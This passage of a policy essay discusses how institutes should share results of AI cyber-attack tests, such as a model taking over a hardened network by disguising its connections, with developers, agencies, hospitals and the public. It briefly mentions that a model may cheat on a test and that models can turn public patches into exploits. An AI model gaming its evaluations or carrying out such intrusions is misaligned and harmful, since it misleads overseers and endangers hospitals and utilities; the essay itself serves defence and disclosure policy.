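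The British health service was warned in time about the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, but the warnings didn't prevent the disruption. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March, and the health service's IT body sent out alerts in March and April. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. The alerts named the patch to install, which made them far more specific than anything in AISI's report on Mythos Preview.

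The workload has since grown. The NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A hospital with two IT staff can't assess a thousand patches individually. In December the NCSC advised replacing or removing any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assuming in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside it. Taking such a system offline may need only a day, so it is one of the few steps that would fit into the four days before Kimi K3's planned release.

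Defenders can also use the strongest closed models to find software flaws before attackers have similar models. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This probably helped an ordinary hospital more than any published score did, because the fixes can arrive as normal updates. But someone still has to write a patch for each flaw, and the hospital has to install it.

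Defenders can act promptly and still be too late to stop some attacks. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task with the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Kimi K3's score of zero on the Chrome tests might have reassured a security manager in July, but a better open model came out only a few weeks later.

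A hospital can't install a Firefox update until Mozilla releases it. Mozilla could shorten the gap by releasing fixes sooner after publishing their code. Until the update arrives, the hospital can only limit the damage, for instance by blocking the browser on a reception computer from patient records that the receptionist doesn't need.

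## How much should be shared, and with whom

The main proposals for sharing test results vary the amount of detail by recipient, because the most useful parts of a result can also help an attacker. They are clearest about what governments and developers should tell each other, and vaguer about what a hospital or water company should be told.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

The most complete design, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, dates from June 2024. Dual-use capabilities can be used for good or for serious harm, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The designers interviewed 66 experts and drew up the plan for the United States.

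The process starts with a "finder", anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, an outside tester, an independent researcher or a government body such as AISI. The finder reports to a coordinator, a central office that judges how serious each report is and passes the important ones to "defenders". Most defenders are federal agencies, each leading a working group on one type of danger. CISA would lead on cyber attacks and the health department on biological weapons. Private companies could join the groups, and the President would hear about anything that threatened hundreds of lives.

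The designers wanted Congress to require developers to report, and suggested several possible homes for the coordinator, including CISA and the institute that became CAISI. They estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That budget is almost as much as CAISI's entire allocation. A report would cover the tests, their results and the developer's planned protections, but not the model's architecture, training data or training methods, which defenders don't need and competitors would want.

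The designers borrowed the order of events from the way software flaws are disclosed. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private, sometimes through a coordinator, and gives the maker time to write a patch before publishing. The designers also borrowed from CISA, which sorts software flaws by the response they need, with labels such as "Track" and "Act". They wanted similar labels for AI abilities so that a company's staff would know when to call the government.

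An invented case illustrates the process. During training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, and the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws across several sectors so that they can be patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

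A year is generous, given that AISI measured an open-weight lag of four to seven months. The utilities in this story get patches but no information about the model. The design explains how a finding reaches CISA in much more detail than how it gets from CISA to a waterworks.

Part of the plan is now out of date. It built on reporting rules in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse now does some of the coordinator's work, but only for software flaws.

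### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the disclosure habits of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, for reasons particular to software. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so withholding it does little to protect users.

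Many misuses of AI have no such remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a gang that faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The gang exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up.

The ability to break into company networks is a mixed case. The model gets in through particular flaws and bad settings, which their owners can fix, but no one is responsible for fixing the ability itself. OpenAI can train its own model to refuse, but that wouldn't stop another company's model from breaking in, and no single repair would protect every network.

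Someone who finds a browser flaw has little more to do after telling the browser's maker. But if a model can take over a well-defended network without help, nearly every organisation with a network has some reason to know, and that is too many people to keep the finding secret.

The difference between a software flaw and a model's general ability also affects when secrecy should end. Researchers who report a flaw often give the maker a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish. The deadline works because one maker can be pressed to release one patch. No single patch protects against a general ability, so an institute that waited for defenders to be ready could wait indefinitely. The dates that matter are the model's release and the arrival of an open-weight model with the same ability, because either could give attackers access to it.

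Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication is less likely to improve security in AI than in computer security. But they were writing about AI research, which may come with code or a trained model, so their conclusion applies more strongly to test transcripts than to test scores.

### What governments should tell each other

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts in other countries. Thurnherr's method depends on whether the information includes a company's secrets and whether, if leaked, it could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute should share the information, provided that sharing does some good. If the answer to either is yes, the institute shouldn't share it for now, except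 perhaps with a close ally. Less clear cases should be decided individually.

| Category | Examples | Benefits | Risks | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Less duplicated work; agreement on how to test | Low | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of risk | A common picture of what models can do; more institutes able to test | A leak could show people how to draw out dangerous abilities; developers may object | Decide case by case |
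| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber attacks on AI companies | More trust; earlier preparation | Leaks to competitors or hostile states; lost cooperation from developers | Don't share by default |

A pre-deployment test result therefore changes category on the day the model comes out. Withholding the result until then protects the developer when it has most to lose, but also keeps defenders from seeing it during the only days when they could prepare before the release. The exception for close allies helps Britain and the United States, but not countries that get their information through the wider network.

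Thurnherr acknowledged that the categories were broad and needed splitting up. Splitting them would remove some of this conflict. A full report on an unreleased model contains plenty that its developer would want to protect. A single sentence from that report, saying that a model can now cross a hardened network on its own, contains no trade secret and wouldn't help anyone build a better model, although it could still encourage an attacker. That sentence might well pass both questions before release, even though the full report would fail. The two questions should work just as well for deciding what to tell a hospital.

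### How experts ranked information sharing

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among priorities for the whole field of AI security. These rankings seem to strongly support sharing more, but the details give less support for warning hospitals.

The researchers interviewed five experts to draw up an initial list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted how many groups were already working on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

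average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

A project therefore scored well if it was important, easy and neglected.

The researchers converted the importance ratings to a steeper scale before averaging them, so that a 5 became 100 points and a 4 became only 10. With so few raters, a single rating could change a project's rank. The second-place project scored 46.75, just behind the leader's 46.89. Assuming all 14 people rated it, it would have dropped to fifth if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5.

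The second-placed project proposed that governments share threat intelligence with AI companies so that the companies could protect themselves. Gekker and colleagues merged it with two others after the scoring. One was a set of recommendations for sharing reports of AI security incidents, which ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness. The other was an organisation for sharing information across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI. The last of these comes closest to a way of warning defenders, and it ranked seventh for importance. Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for the incident-reporting recommendations.

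The experts thought information should move more freely, but nobody asked them whether AISI should tell a water company about a test result. The discussion of the merged priority recommends putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, which suits a warning that may be worth much less in three months. It also suggests funding an AI-ISAC through membership fees, which would probably keep out the small utilities that most need one.

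### Objections to sharing more

Sharing detailed test results can help attackers. MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, faced this problem when it tested how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the consortium published an overall grade for each model but pooled the results for each type of harm across models, so readers can't look up which model is easiest to misuse for a particular purpose. It judged each piece of information by the worst harm that could realistically follow from publishing it, because nobody can take back a published result.

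That is a good rule for publication, but it is too strict for a private warning, where the institute chooses who reads it and can leave out the commands. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that the most skilled attackers could work out a method themselves and the least skilled couldn't apply it, so a leak mainly helps those in between. A model that can carry out the whole attack presumably makes this middle group larger, which is a reason to be more careful with transcripts than an institute would have been in 2020.

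Sharing a test score can do harm even without details of the test. People have said that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it worked. Similarly, a hostile government might invest more in AI hacking after reading that it succeeds. But developers tend to advertise their models' abilities at launch, so this information seldom stays secret after release.

Test results can also reveal a company's commercial plans. A model that is unusually good at hacking is probably good at ordinary programming too, and a competitor that hears about it a month early might rush out its own model and cut short the safety testing. Institutes could report only that a model has crossed a high threshold, and share the details after release. They could also leave out the company's name, though with so few leading developers, people in the industry would often guess it. Some recipients, such as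 Google and Microsoft, are also competitors. They belong among the defenders because other organisations depend on their services, but they also build AI models.

If institutes share results more widely, developers might withdraw access, as the testing agreements allow. An institute could reduce this risk by settling in advance what it will pass on and to whom. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses such terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It accepts that developers may want notice of a disclosure and a chance to review it, but warns that overly restrictive terms could delay the disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. A fair compromise might give the developer, say, two days to correct mistakes and remove trade secrets, but no power to stop the warning. A law requiring developers to provide access would reduce the risk of withdrawal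 much more than such terms would.

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. A model may have cheated on the test, or the testers may have left a mistake in the network, as AISI did with the router in Zero Energy. At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons adopted the condition that such sensitive results should come with margins of error. It withheld the detailed results partly because it couldn't yet meet that condition for them.

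How accurate a warning needs to be, though, depends on what the recipient would do with it. Suppose a water company can close its unused remote-login pages for £5,000, and an intrusion would cost it £1 million. Closing them is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an intrusion by more than half a percentage point, so even an uncertain warning may justify it. Replacing a control system for £800,000 would take far better evidence. An institute could therefore send early results, say how confident it is in them, and recommend only cheap steps until it has checked the results. It can't do this too often, because a security team that has had five false alarms may ignore the next warning.

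The hardest objection to sharing warnings widely is that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a warning, sending it to 20 of them carries a 2% risk of a leak, and sending it to 1,000 carries a 63% risk. The safe course is to tell only a few large organisations with good security. These already have the most money and staff, and smaller ones such as rural hospitals would be left out.

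*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving defenders better access to AI, separates "low-maturity critical actors" from "keystone defenders". The two groups need different things. A large software supplier can use a transcript, and its repairs will reach thousands of small customers who never see the warning. A small waterworks mostly needs instructions, which contain little that an attacker could use. The institute could share the detailed version with only a few dozen suppliers and cyber agencies, and write the instructions assuming they will leak. Large organisations would still hear first and understand more.

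### One finding at four levels of detail

The table uses AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the hardened network that the model took over in every run, as an example of how this could work. AISI has published a version for everyone. The other three versions, for OpenAI, the NCSC and an ISAC for hospitals, are a possible design, not a record of what AISI sent.

| Recipient | What it receives | What AISI removes | Reason for removing it |
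|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts, settings and the result of every run | The range's full design; any secret NCSC knowledge about real attackers | OpenAI could train a model on the design, which would spoil later tests; it has no need for the secrets |
| NCSC | Transcripts, methods that worked, defences that failed, planned release date | How OpenAI's safeguards work and how it built the model | The NCSC can't repair these, and a leak would help competitors and jailbreakers |
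| Hospital ISAC | The main stages of the attack, signs to look for in logs, which jobs to do first | Transcripts, commands and attack code; OpenAI's name until release | With so many members, a leak is likely |
| Public | Success rate, time, cost, limits of the test, general advice | Detailed warning signs; weaknesses particular to hospital equipment | Attackers could avoid the signs and look for the weaknesses |

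The information shared about the router mistake, which let the model disguise its connections as internal, would depend on the recipient. OpenAI would see the exact commands the model used. The NCSC would also learn which setting was wrong and what the disguised connections looked like in the logs. The ISAC would tell hospitals to check that outside traffic can't be mistaken for internal traffic, perhaps with instructions for the routers that hospitals often buy. The public would learn that an accidental error had helped the model, which matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give the result.

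If the transcripts are removed, the ISAC can't check whether the NCSC has understood the attack correctly. A hospital that isn't told the developer's name can't look up when the model is due, so the warning should at least say whether to expect the model in weeks or months.

Some information, such as the disabled safeguards, should stay in all four versions. AISI mentioned them in the abstract of its report, and a hospital that missed this might think any customer could order such an attack. A retelling can include the caveats. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentioned the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the setup error in its opening paragraph. But headlines have less room, and Constantin's gave only the time of the fastest run.

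The four versions can go out at different times. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four days after AISI finished testing it, so OpenAI and the NCSC could have had their versions before the release. If the ISAC had sent its version on release day, hospitals would have had it 14 days before the public report, and protecting OpenAI's launch would no longer have been a reason to wait.

### What developers promise to tell governments

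Developers often know about a dangerous ability before any institute does, because they test their own models during training. Many have published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will identify and control severe risks. Some of these include a promise to inform a government.

The promises vary in firmness. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level at the time. The promise had a clear trigger but no deadline. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its danger thresholds and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. The company would judge for itself whether each condition applied. If it decided that its safeguards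 had dealt with the risk, the promise would not apply, even though a competitor's model might soon have the same ability without those safeguards.

Neither promise covered utilities or hospitals, and either company could change its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important decisions. The scores measure only what the companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may still alert CISA promptly.

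California's SB 53 adds some pressure by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, though Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company that promised only to "aim to" share information would be hard to fine, so the law may encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, but a high score on a hacking test does not by itself count as an incident.

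A developer could make a much firmer promise without revealing anything about its models. It could promise to tell CISA and the NCSC within 48 hours whenever one of its models first completes a simulated attack on a company network, whether or not the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. It could also agree in advance that both agencies may share a version of the report without trade secrets with the organisations they advise.
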